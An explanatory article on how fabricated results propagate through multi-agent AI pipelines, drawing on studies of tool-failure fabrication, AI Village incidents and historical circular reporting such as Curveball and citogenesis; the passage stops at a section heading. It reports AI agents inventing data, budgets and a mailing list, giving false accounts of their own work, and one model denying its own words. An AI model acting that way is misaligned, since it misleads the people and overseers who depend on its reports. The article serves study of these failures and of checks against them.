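# How fabricated results spread through multi-agent and multi-step AI pipelines

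## Agents, handoffs and fabricated results

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue the text it receives. By itself it produces only text. Developers turn it into an *agent* by giving it a role, a *memory* (notes that last from one step to the next) and usually *tools*, such as a web search, a database query or a calculator. To use a tool, the model writes a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format. The software around the model, the *harness*, runs the request and adds the result to the model's *context*, which is all the text the model has when it writes its next output. The model then writes again, and this repeats until it produces a final answer. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

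Developers also link agents together, so that one agent's output becomes part of another's input. Any such series is a *pipeline*, and its components may be agents, single model calls or people. This lets components specialise and work at the same time, but if one invents a result, the next may mistake it for a real one and build on it. The reader of the final output then sees a conclusion that includes the invented result and appears to have the support of several agents.

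### Three agents write a report

In a made-up example, a user wants a short report on a country's electric bus market. A researcher agent looks up the number of new registrations and writes that, according to the national vehicle registry, there were 1,240 last year. An analyst agent compares this with 1,000 the year before and calculates growth of 24%. A writer agent then writes that demand "grew by almost a quarter".

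Here each agent passes its work to the next, so the three form a *chain*. They could instead form a *star*, in which a central agent, the *orchestrator*, assigns work to the others, its *subagents*, and everything they produce goes back through it. In a *mesh*, every agent reads every other agent's messages. These patterns are called *topologies*. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) represents each as a directed graph, with an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first agent's output goes into the second agent's context. Errors can travel along these arrows.

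Anthropic's research system is arranged as a star, with a lead agent at the center. The lead agent plans the work and saves the plan to memory, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). It then creates subagents that search in parallel, each with its own context, and send back summaries of what they found. When the lead agent has enough information, a separate agent adds citations to the report.

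### What crosses a handoff

A *handoff* is the point at which one component's output enters another's context. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the word more narrowly, only for cases where a specialist agent takes over the conversation. It contrasts this with a manager that calls specialists as tools and keeps control of the reply. The difference matters little for fabricated results, because in both cases one agent works from text that another agent wrote.

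According to Anthropic's developer guide to subagents, an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context and receives only the wording of the assignment from the parent agent. Its tool calls and their results stay in its own context, and only its final message goes back to the parent. Claude Code, the Anthropic software that runs these agents, scans that message before the parent reads it. The scan checks for text that imitates system tags or conversation markers and for mentions of permission settings. It never removes or rewords what the subagent wrote, so an invented number would reach the parent unchanged.

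Agents from different companies have even less information about each other. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google launched in 2025, lets one agent delegate a task to another. One goal in Google's specification is for agents to cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the delegating agent instead receives the state of the task, messages, *artifacts* (the protocol's word for what the task produced) and a card that describes the other agent.

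There are sound reasons for this. A subagent can read dozens of files without filling the parent's context with them, and a company may not want to expose how its agent works. But a checker would need the material that stays behind. In the bus example, the analyst has a sentence about a lookup in the registry but no record of the lookup itself, so it would have the same sentence if the registry's site had never loaded and the researcher had made the figure up.

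Detail doesn't help a downstream agent tell fabricated results from real ones either, because a fabricated result can show the same signs of careful work. In one set of test runs in *AgentAM* (2026), a study of an agent that advises on metal 3D printing, 80.4% of runs contained a tool call that the model had only written out as text. In 17.5% of runs, the model also wrote the tool's result. One such result was a "spatter index" of 1.41, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.28 to 1.54 and an R² (a measure of how well a statistical model fits its data) of 0.87.

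People also accept fabricated results. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), three annotators labelled 100 agent runs as correct or incorrect. By majority vote, they marked as correct eight runs in which the agent had executed no tool and had only described a plausible outcome. The annotators had only a description of each task and no record of the right values, so the finding is weak evidence about careful auditors. However, an agent that receives a finished report is in a similar position.

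### Fabricated results, mistakes, stale facts and lies

A *fabricated result* is an output that a component presents as observed, computed or retrieved when no such observation, computation or source exists. The bus figure is fabricated if the researcher never reached the registry. If the researcher reached the registry but copied the number from the wrong row, the figure is an ordinary mistake that anyone can find by opening the table. If the researcher correctly copied the number from a three-year-old table that was once accurate, the figure is stale.

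It is not always clear whether a result counts as fabricated. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an agent whose file-reading tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added those rows and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the true total was $48,750. The agent had not computed a total across all rows, so the answer counts as fabricated even though it was calculated from real data.

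Staleness can turn into fabrication in a similar way. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, count expired data among their eight types of tool failure, and an agent that presents the expired value as current, with no warning, asserts something its tool did not tell it. Their labels for an agent's answer are useful beyond the one experiment. Suppose someone asks for a bank balance and the tool returns garbled characters. An honest report withholds the balance and gives the garbled reply as the reason. An *unfaithful refusal* also withholds it but invents the reason, for instance that the agent has no access to balances. A hedged answer gives a value with a warning. A fabrication gives a value, such as $4,182.30, with no warning at all. (Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when the agent passes on the garbled characters as though they were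 the balance.)

Lying requires a particular state of mind, and so does a finding of misconduct under the US rule for federally funded health research. The rule covers fabrication but excludes honest error, as the Report on Research Compliance (2024) noted, and the person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*. The definition of a fabricated result above has no such condition. It depends on how an output relates to the record of what happened, which an investigator can often establish from logs without knowing what a language model intends.

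A fabricated result can look like a lie when it is read alongside the agent's log. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes runs in which the agent logged "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose of the drug Xarelto. In other runs, the agent wrote a synthetic report, opened it, and analysed it as if it were a source. A fabricated result can therefore pass from one step to the next through a file, even when only one agent is involved.

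### When tools fail quietly

The origin of a fabricated result matters here mainly because it affects what the receiver can know about the result. Sethi and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions that it could answer only through a tool, and made the tool return nothing usable. Overall, 14.10% of the responses were dishonest, meaning fabrications or unfaithful refusals. The rate was zero when the tool's reply carried an error status, but 45.3% when the reply carried the status "ok" and the value had been blanked out.

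Kaynar and colleagues found a similar split with four other models, in 2,100 runs with deliberately broken tools. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. Agents gave such an answer in 38.3% of cases when the data was truncated but plausible, and in 15.3% when the tool refused permission. They admitted failure in 78.1% of the permission refusals. When the tool returned partial or corrupted data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. The researchers call this unquestioning acceptance "silent ingestion".

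The failures that most often lead a model to invent a result leave no error message, so the next step in the pipeline has none to find. When a failure does produce an error message, the model can pass it on. Anthropic's engineers found in practice that telling an agent that a tool is failing, and letting it adapt, "works surprisingly well". Sethi and colleagues reduced the dishonest rate to 0.87% by adding one sentence that required the model to declare the retrieval OK or FAILED before it answered.

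Gurram tested 13 models, most of them older ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found that they reported tool results without any executed call in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The harness caused much of this. Proprietary models finished 469 runs without any tool having run, though not all of those runs ended in an invented result. In 462 of the 469 runs, the model wrote a tool call and a final answer in a single output, and the harness accepted the answer and stopped before running the call. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs under this harness and in 93.5% under a different interface. These rates therefore describe a model together with its harness, and they can't be assumed to hold for current systems.

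In an early version of their monitor, Kaynar and colleagues asked a stronger model whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The later version used code to compare the answer with the tool outputs, and it helped cut the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 10.8%. That comparison requires the tool outputs, which usually aren't passed on at a handoff.

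### Origin and adoption

Why a component fabricates a result and why that result spreads are separate questions. Even rare fabrications can make a pipeline dangerous if they all reach the final output, while frequent ones can be tolerable if the next step discards most of them. Jamshidi (2026) notes in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* that an agent that sees several others repeat an unsupported claim may also treat their agreement as evidence for it.

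Xie and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in a single claim small enough to be plainly right or wrong. The claim is a *factuality error* if it contradicts the outside reference for the task, such as a verified tool output or a known correct answer. It is a *faithfulness error* if the agent was supposed to rely on the evidence in its context, or said it was, and that evidence contradicts the claim or fails to support it. A claim can be both. The researcher's invented 1,240 is a faithfulness error whatever the true number is, and it is also a factuality error unless the guess happens to be right.

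Xie and colleagues count messages from upstream agents as part of an agent's evidence, so when the analyst repeats the researcher's figure of 1,240, it is faithful to its evidence. The number is still false, but a check that compares the analyst's output with its context will find nothing wrong. The faithfulness error is visible only at the step where the number was fabricated.

In their terms, a receiver shows *adoption* of a claim when it states the claim or something that entails it. It also does so when it relies on the claim, so that its conclusion or action would fail without it. Repeating a claim in order to reject it does not count. The writer's "almost a quarter" is adoption by reliance, because the sentence depends on the figure 1,240 without stating it. A search for the figure would therefore miss the sentence.

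Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes a similar episode. In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company staffed by AI agents and asked them about their weekend. One, named Tyler, described a Saturday morning hike at Point Reyes. Several others invented hiking stories of their own rather than repeating his. After Ratliff logged off, the agents went on planning a company outing in the wilderness until their prepaid credit ran out. The plan relied on a premise that all the stories shared, that the agents had bodies.

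### A ten-step calculation

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why the behaviour of receivers matters so much. Suppose a pipeline has ten steps, and each step independently has a 2% chance of producing one fabricated result. The chance that a run contains none is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so about 18% of runs contain at least one. The expected number per run is 10 × 0.02 = 0.20, or 20 per hundred runs. If nobody checks, all of them reach the end of the pipeline.

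Now let every later step catch each fabricated result with probability 0.3, and remove it. One that enters at step 1 has to get past nine checks, and its chance of doing so is 0.7⁹, about 4%. One that enters at step 10 faces no check at all. The expected number that survive is

0.02 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁹) ≈ 0.02 × 3.24 ≈ 0.065.

So a rather poor checker, one that misses seven inventions in ten, removes about two thirds of them when there are enough of its kind in a row. Most of what remains comes from the last three steps, where few checks are left. (The sum counts only the original inventions. If the analyst has already computed a growth rate from 1,240, removing the 1,240 later does not remove the growth rate.)

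The fall from 0.20 to 0.065 depends on two assumptions: that receivers check, and that their checks are independent of one another.

Gurram's data give some reason to doubt the assumption that receivers check what they are given, at least within a single agent. He replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester for London, and let the agent continue. Among the tasks where the altered call ran without errors, the models had solved 277 in a matching run without the change. With the change, they got 186 of those wrong (67%). It was rare for an agent to notice the wrong result and repeat the call correctly. The experiment used mostly older models and tested wrong lookups rather than invented ones, but it does not suggest that each later step catches 30% of errors.

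Independence between checks matters about as much. Suppose all ten steps run on the same model, and if one later step misses a fabricated result, they all do. A fabricated result from any of the first nine steps then survives with probability 0.7, whether one check follows or nine, and the expected number of fabricated results at the end is 0.02 × (1 + 9 × 0.7), or about 0.146.

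## The contact list that never existed: AI Village, 2025

In the ten-step calculation, a receiver either removes a fabricated result or lets it through, but a receiver can also write the result into its own notes and spend days acting on it. That happened in June 2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together on open-ended goals. One agent invented a mailing list of 93 people, and four agents went looking for it.

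### Four agents with separate notes

AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do, started the Village in April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and an email account, and all of them read and write in one group chat, which makes the Village a mesh. At the time, human viewers could also write in the chat, and the agents ran for two hours each weekday.

*How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026) lists what goes into an agent's context: a description of its situation and tools, its memory, recent chat messages, and its own recent actions and thoughts. The list does not include other agents' actions, so an agent learns what the others did mainly from their own written accounts.

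The memory is text that the agent writes itself. About every 40 actions, the software asks the agent to note whatever it wants to keep, adds the note to the earlier ones and starts a new session. When the notes grow too long, the agent rewrites them in a shorter form. So there are handoffs between agents, and there is also one from each agent to its own next session. (Binksmith was writing a year after the incident, and details such as the number 40 may have changed.)

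On 15 May 2025 the organisers set the goal "Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person". By the time of the mailing list, the four agents were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

### An imaginary budget and an unread draft

Before it invented the contact list, o3 had made up a budget. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, which the organisers published the month after the event, o3 did this within the first hours and began looking for a venue based on that budget. Sonnet negotiated with one venue by email before learning that it cost $7,500. Later, when the agents wanted to phone a library, o3 insisted that it would handle the calls, although it had neither a phone nor a voice.

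These inventions were tested against the outside world fairly soon. The venue quoted a price nobody could pay. Sonnet asked the organisers to make the call instead, and a viewer then pointed out that the library took bookings online.

Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, spent only two days in the Village in May. AI Digest's profile page, *o4-mini*, reports that the model gave the length of the story's master draft as 4,500 words, or 8,000 with all the branches, without ever having opened it. In a message reproduced in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, an organiser named Adam challenged the model and warned that made-up answers would "confuse the viewers and your fellow agents". The model replied that it "shouldn't have presented assumptions as facts". The memory it left behind gives its objective as consolidating "narrative fragments", so its notes seem to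 reflect the correction.

### Ninety-three names

According to the recap, the organisers eventually told the agents to stop looking for venues and pick a park. Sonnet made a sign-up form and began advertising the event on Twitter. Then o3 mentioned a 93-person mailing list, "for no apparent reason" as AI Digest puts it, and told Sonnet to look it up.

An instruction to look something up implies that it exists. Sonnet created a file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story, instead of answering that it had found no list. The file was empty, but its name implied that someone had exported 93 contacts, so an agent that opened it would see the same thing as after a failed export. How much the file contributed to what followed has to be inferred, because the organisers do not trace how each agent read it.

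All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list. Several people told them repeatedly that the file had never existed, but they kept searching. Eventually Opus tried to "rebuild" the list from its mailbox and ended up with the agents' own addresses and the organisers' helpdesk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venue contacts. o3 later added some media outlets around San Francisco. The real addresses made the list harder to recognise as an invention, though hardly any of them belonged to a likely guest. After the four days, the agents accepted that the original had never existed.

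*What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky, 2026) gives a figure of more than eight hours, which fits four days at two hours a day. Those four days were about a sixth of the 25 weekdays between the announcement of the goal and the event. The event still took place, on 18 June in Dolores Park, with 23 people.

The timeline page for this goal has a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AI Digest warns may contain inaccuracies. It places the list on day 63 of the Village, a week before the decision to use a park, whereas the recap places it after that decision. According to the summary, o3 also reported SHA-256 hashes for files that were not there. A SHA-256 hash is a string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents, so a hash for a missing file would be a very convincing fabrication. But the recap doesn't mention the hashes, and AI Digest's *o3*, a profile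 also written by a model, mentions them only in connection with a later project. Without a transcript to confirm them, the hashes are best left out of the case.

### Why the search went on

The organisers' explanation has two parts: o3 invented more than the other agents did, and the others tended to take statements at face value and write them into their memories. Adam gave the agents a similar diagnosis on day 73, telling them that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". (He was writing about sign-up responses that the agents thought they had lost, and he did not mention the list by name. The two false claims are at least closely related.)

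Each agent in the Village kept its own notes, with no shared store, and several had copied the same claim from the chat. An agent that checked its notes would find the list mentioned there, and if it asked a colleague, the colleague would find it in their notes too. Their agreement added no evidence, because all the entries went back to o3. People have long made the same mistake with human sources, where it is called *circular reporting*.

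Notes also make the original claim more likely to outlast its correction. Chat messages drop out of an agent's context as newer ones arrive, but its notes are loaded again in every session. A correction made in chat lasts only if the agent also writes it down, and even then the old note may remain beside it. This follows from the design Binksmith describes, but the organisers did not measure how much it affected this case.

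*What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, 2025) reports that o3 often invented placeholder data when it could not find the real thing, including, in one case, a name and password for a Twitter account. Tekofsky guesses that the words marking such data as invented are lost when o3 condenses its memory, and that o3 then takes the data for real. She reports that o3 invented placeholders far more than other models in the Village, but gives no counts. The mailing list may have begun as such a placeholder, but nobody has shown that it did.

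Searching could not settle whether the document existed, because a search would come up empty whether the file was lost or imaginary. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes an incident in which Village agents invented a document, hunted for it for a day and took the humans' denial for gaslighting. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, does not say whether this document was the contact list. She points out that the agents' logs proved only that they had searched, not that the document existed. An agent later described the episode in a history of the Village as the moment when the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

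The agents had some reason to distrust the viewers. A few viewers had reminded them that they had no budget or offered to make phone calls, but others had asked for emails about budgies and sent them to look at cat pictures. Agents that believed every visitor would have got even less done. Their trust in o3 is harder to defend, since its budget and phone had both turned out to be imaginary. Over o3's whole stay, AI Digest counts 192 requests from it to other agents, who agreed to 96% of them and followed through on 71%. These figures cover requests, not factual claims, and don't single out the mailing list. o3 also agreed to all 51 requests it received, so agreeing was probably customary among the agents and not a sign of particular trust in o3.

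Sonnet did check o3 on at least one occasion. While the agents were organising the event, viewers pressed for a public vote on whether o3 should keep leading the work. o3 announced a result in its own favour without looking at the poll. Sonnet looked and found that 9 of the 13 votes had gone against o3, which then stepped down. Sonnet could check this claim by opening the poll, but there was no document that could have shown the mailing list to be false.

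True information did not always spread as well. Gemini made artwork for the story and emailed an image to all the other agents, who ignored it. AI Digest has no firm explanation for the difference. o3's claim may have stayed in circulation because it came with a job for another agent.

### Agreement against one's own evidence

In a 2026 review, Tekofsky attributes the spread of the list to "sycophantic agreement", but the incident alone cannot establish that. Sonnet, Gemini and Opus had no direct evidence against the list at first, so they might have believed a colleague without any wish to please it.

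A later episode is more telling because one of the agents had the contrary evidence in its own notes. In autumn 2025, the Village's Claude agents were promoting a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Heifer International, a charity, turned it down in separate replies to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". Opus 4.1 understood its own rejection correctly. Tekofsky found that its memory then held both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim, and that over tens of emails the claim grew into a story that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world.

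So a lack of contrary information cannot be the whole explanation. Still, the agents were writing promotional emails, and they also made up endorsements for a puzzle game without a colleague having misreported any to them. Trying to write a persuasive pitch may have mattered as much as agreement among agents.

Tekofsky calls the Village an existence proof, meaning that it shows a behaviour can happen but gives little evidence of how often. It runs one instance of each model with one accumulated memory, so nobody can tell whether a second o3, starting with fresh notes, would have invented the list. The organisers suspect that the venue search would have gone better under a Claude model, but they did not rerun it to check.

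### Newer models in 2026

The organisers removed o3 at the end of November 2025, after what Tekofsky describes as months of spreading hallucinated information. She also reports that agents from late 2025 tended to be more truthful than earlier ones, and that GPT-5.2 had not invented resources such as a phone or a budget. Observations from 2026 suggest that the agents could still talk one another into things.

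In March 2026, AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* reported on a game in which twelve agents built a role-playing game while secretly chosen saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into it. DeepSeek-V3.2 became suspicious of GPT-5, which had been fairly quiet because of technical problems. DeepSeek examined the white space in one of GPT-5's scripts and reported finding the word "egg". Kozobarich explains that it had assigned the letters E and G to irregular indentation that encoded nothing. Every other agent accepted the finding, and they voted GPT-5 out unanimously, though it had never been a saboteur. The rules rewarded suspicion, so the vote is a poor guide to ordinary office work, but any of the agents could have examined the same script.

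During the same game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 let slip in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied saying so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs. Some agents could not find the message and began to doubt the evidence, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for "amplifying unverified information". The group had a true record but lost confidence in it because one member kept denying it. Kozobarich uses the phrase "consensus has gravity" to describe this general tendency in the Village.

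A case from August 2026 shows how quickly an interpretation can enter an agent's memory. Claude Opus 4.6 owed a loan on Manifold, a prediction market with its own currency, when someone broke into its account. According to floomf2653's *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, users then pressed it to repay, and GLM-5.2, which was looking after the agents' well-being, announced a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". About half an hour later, Opus 4.6 changed a line in its memory from ignoring all spam to ignoring "ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". The next day, Claude Opus 4.5 found messages it had sent about repayment, did not remember them and concluded that someone had impersonated it. GLM-5.2 accepted this as another instance of the pattern it was tracking, and three of the agents included the claim of impersonation in a draft post.

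The writer is pseudonymous and had followed the Village for only several days, but links most of these steps to the Village's recordings, where others can check them. The evidence that Opus 4.5 sent the messages is stronger than the evidence for why Opus 4.6 refused to pay. The phrase "pressure campaign" had some basis, since there was a break-in and some of the messages were hostile.

Agents can also talk each other out of false claims. By June 2026 Gemini 2.5 Pro had been convinced for weeks that an adversary was sabotaging its computer. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* describes how, in one afternoon, the other agents reasoned with it, it ran network diagnostics that disproved the idea, and it formally retracted the claim. Gemini could run a test for itself, which nobody searching for the mailing list could do. The other agents also had time to help, but AI Village's *Saving Gemini*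 makes clear that the organisers had asked them to, so the case is no evidence that they would have stepped in on their own.

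## Circular reporting before and after language models

In *circular reporting*, a claim appears to come from several sources, but they all got it from the same one, as with the mailing list in AI Village. It often happens by accident. An intelligence service may tell two allies the same thing, and if both pass it on without naming the origin, a third country receives what look like two independent reports.

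*Citogenesis* is circular reporting through Wikipedia. An editor adds a claim without a source, and a journalist copies it without mentioning where it came from. Another editor then finds the journalist's article and cites it to support the claim. Anyone who later checks the claim finds a respectable source for it. The word comes from a November 2011 comic in Randall Munroe's web series xkcd.

### Three reports or three copies

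Suppose an analyst gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. A report then arrives that would be four times as likely to appear if the claim were true as if it were false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the analyst should multiply the odds by 4. Three independent reports of this kind multiply them by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64:

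1/9 × 64 = 64/9, a probability of 64/73, or about 88%.

If the second and third reports merely copy the first, they would have arrived whether the claim was true or not. Only the first counts:

1/9 × 4 = 4/9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

An analyst who mistakes the copies for separate reports is therefore fairly sure of something that is more likely false than true.

In practice the analyst may not know whether the reports are copies. Let each independent report have an 80% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, which gives the same factor of 4. If there is a 10% chance that all three go back to one report, the combined factor is

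(0.9 × 0.8³ + 0.1 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 20,

and the probability drops from 88% to 69%. With an even chance of copying, it drops to 41%. A small suspicion matters this much because three sources rarely make the same error separately (0.2³ is 0.8%), whereas one error and two copies need only a single mistake.

### Curveball

"Curveball" was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations about these weapons in February 2003. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, both major US investigations found that Curveball was the main source, at second hand, for what Powell said. One of the investigations, by a commission that reported in 2005, traced the route of Curveball's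 claims in detail.

The foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball itself and would not let the Americans debrief him. It gave its reports to Defense HUMINT, the Pentagon office that collects intelligence from human sources, which sent almost 100 of them to other agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. Defense HUMINT officials saw their office as a "conduit" and left it to the analysts to judge whether he was telling the truth. But the analysts had little beyond the text of the reports. They could check whether the plants he described were technically possible and whether the reports were consistent, but not whether he had ever worked in such a plant. They believed him largely because his descriptions were detailed and technically sound.

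The wording of the claim became firmer in successive reports. In December 2000, a special intelligence report attributed it to a single source and added that nobody could confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. In October 2001, CIA analysts wrote that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three such agents. A year later the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the US agencies, stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and credited the information on mobile plants to multiple sources. It also called Curveball "credible". The analysts apparently meant that the plants he described could work, but a reader would have thought they meant he was reliable.

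Three people besides Curveball reported on mobile plants, so the case was not purely circular reporting. But each supplied only one report, and one of them retracted his story in October 2003. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. Defense HUMINT warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report or attach the warning to it, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise the report as his. By July the report was in use again, and it contributed to the Estimate and Powell's speech.

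After the invasion, Curveball also corroborated his own account. Coalition forces found two trailers in spring 2003, and a CIA assessment presented them as probable weapons plants. When Curveball saw photographs of them, he pointed out components like those he had described. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the war, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

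Apparent corroboration also made people less inclined to check. At a lunch in autumn 2002, a representative of the foreign service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief says he passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed other reporting supported the assessment. Accounts differ on what happened to the warning after that. The CIA's director and deputy director at the time both told the commission that they did not remember any such warning before the war, and the commission found no evidence that the doubts reached Powell.

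Satellite images also contradicted Curveball's account, showing a wall across the path his trailers were supposed to take. The analysts set this aside and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. When UN inspectors had searched for years and found no mobile plants, the CIA interpreted this in a memorandum as a sign that the plants were well hidden.

The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. He could not explain the wall. He had also claimed to be present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but travel records put him outside Iraq at the time. The CIA withdrew his reports, but that did not undo the conclusions people had already drawn from them. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* noted the commission's finding that he had influenced assessments even on subjects about which he claimed no inside knowledge.

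### The Niger documents

The forged Niger uranium documents are a clearer case of one source appearing as several. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about an alleged sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, one of which claimed to quote the agreement word for word. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents about the same deal. The CIA did not examine them for months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency did, it quickly concluded that they were forgeries. One document referred to a meeting on Wednesday 7 July 2000, but that date was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that the earlier reports were based on the same forgeries.

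The British government had stated publicly that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa, and President Bush cited this claim in January 2003. The Butler Review, a British inquiry that reported in 2004, found that the claim did not derive from the forged documents, which the government did not have when it made its assessment. It said several sources had indicated that Iraqi officials visited Niger in 1999 to acquire uranium. The review therefore called the claim well-founded, though it found no conclusive evidence that Iraq had bought any uranium. The CIA, however, had decided in June 2003 that without the forgeries there was not enough other reporting to show that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. The disagreement is largely about how much independent evidence remained, and outsiders cannot settle it without the secret reports.

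### The Brazilian aardvark

In July 2008, Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". The name was a private joke, as he and his brother had mistaken some coatis for aardvarks on a trip to Brazil. He gave no source. About a year later, he searched for the name and found it on hundreds of websites.

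In June 2010, several British newspapers used the name in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain. At some point, Wikipedia's article cited one of these stories as evidence for the name, completing the loop. The university presses of Chicago and Cambridge also published books that used the name. The joke lasted almost six years, until Eric Randall revealed it in The New Yorker in May 2014.

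On Wikipedia's discussion page for the article, an editor then asked that nobody restore the name without a source from before 2008. This is a good test of independence, because a text older than the joke cannot have copied it. An anonymous contributor objected that the editor was using one newspaper article to prove another wrong. The contributor added that coatis were now known as Brazilian aardvarks on the internet, so the article should include the name and explain how it arose. This is a fair point about a name, since people can make a name real by using it, but repeating Curveball's claims about mobile plants could not make the plants real.

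Copies can also bring back a claim that someone has already corrected. In 2007, an editor wrote that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". The sentence disappeared in 2010 and returned in 2015 with a source from 2011. The linguist Ben Zimmer later traced the word to the 2007 edit.

### Invented references

Language models can now supply the unsourced claim that starts such a loop. In the scholarly record, this claim is often a reference to a paper that does not exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles.

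Even before language models, formatting problems and gaps in the databases made some references impossible to match to a publication. The researchers therefore measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its earlier level, and attributed the rise to invention. By August 2025 the excess was between 0.21% and 1.91% of references, depending on the collection. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimate 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method cannot identify which references are invented. The link to language models is indirect, but papers with stronger signs of model-assisted writing also had more such references.

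Later checks removed few of the invented references. An estimated 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Editing and peer review therefore removed about 15%, half the rate assumed for a single weak checker in the ten-step calculation.

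Smaller audits support the general picture. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one non-existent reference at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent conference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Ansari of 100 invented references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. All 100 had several wrong details, and 66 were complete fabrications.

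A reference that does not turn up in a search may still be real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, found 30 invented references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. Most references that looked suspicious were ordinary errors or valid variants.

An invented reference becomes circular reporting when other papers seem to confirm it, and Zhao and colleagues found signs that this is happening. A growing number of the titles they could not match to any publication already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, so an author who looks up such a title will find an entry for it. The researchers suggest that authors and automated tools build on earlier reference lists, but they did not trace the copying title by title. Language models could also have invented the same title more than once, and a later section discusses such shared errors.

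Their own method has the same weakness. They counted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited the title. This rule avoids rejecting obscure real works, but it would also accept an invented title that enough authors had copied. That makes the estimate more likely to be too low than too high, and the rule will become less reliable as invented titles accumulate.

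*GhostCite* (2026), another study of citations, describes the effect on readers as "an illusion of evidential support". It also warns that future models may learn invented references from the papers they are trained on, and reproduce them. Zhao and colleagues expect the same but did not test it.

A journal can publish fabricated sources that are labelled as placeholders. In September 2026, the medical journal Cureus retracted a systematic review of small language models in healthcare. Readers often rely on a systematic review, which summarises the existing studies on a question, instead of reading the studies themselves. According to the notice, *Retraction* (Khalpey, King and Abraham, 2026), 25 of the 35 studies listed as included matched no identifiable source, and the review's own tables labelled them "[Placeholder]". The authors accepted these findings but wanted to correct the article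 rather than retract it. It is unclear from the notice whether a language model produced the entries. Unlike o3's placeholders in AI Village, which may have lost their labels, these were still labelled in the published review, and the journal investigated only after a reader complained.

### A nonsense phrase and an invented disease

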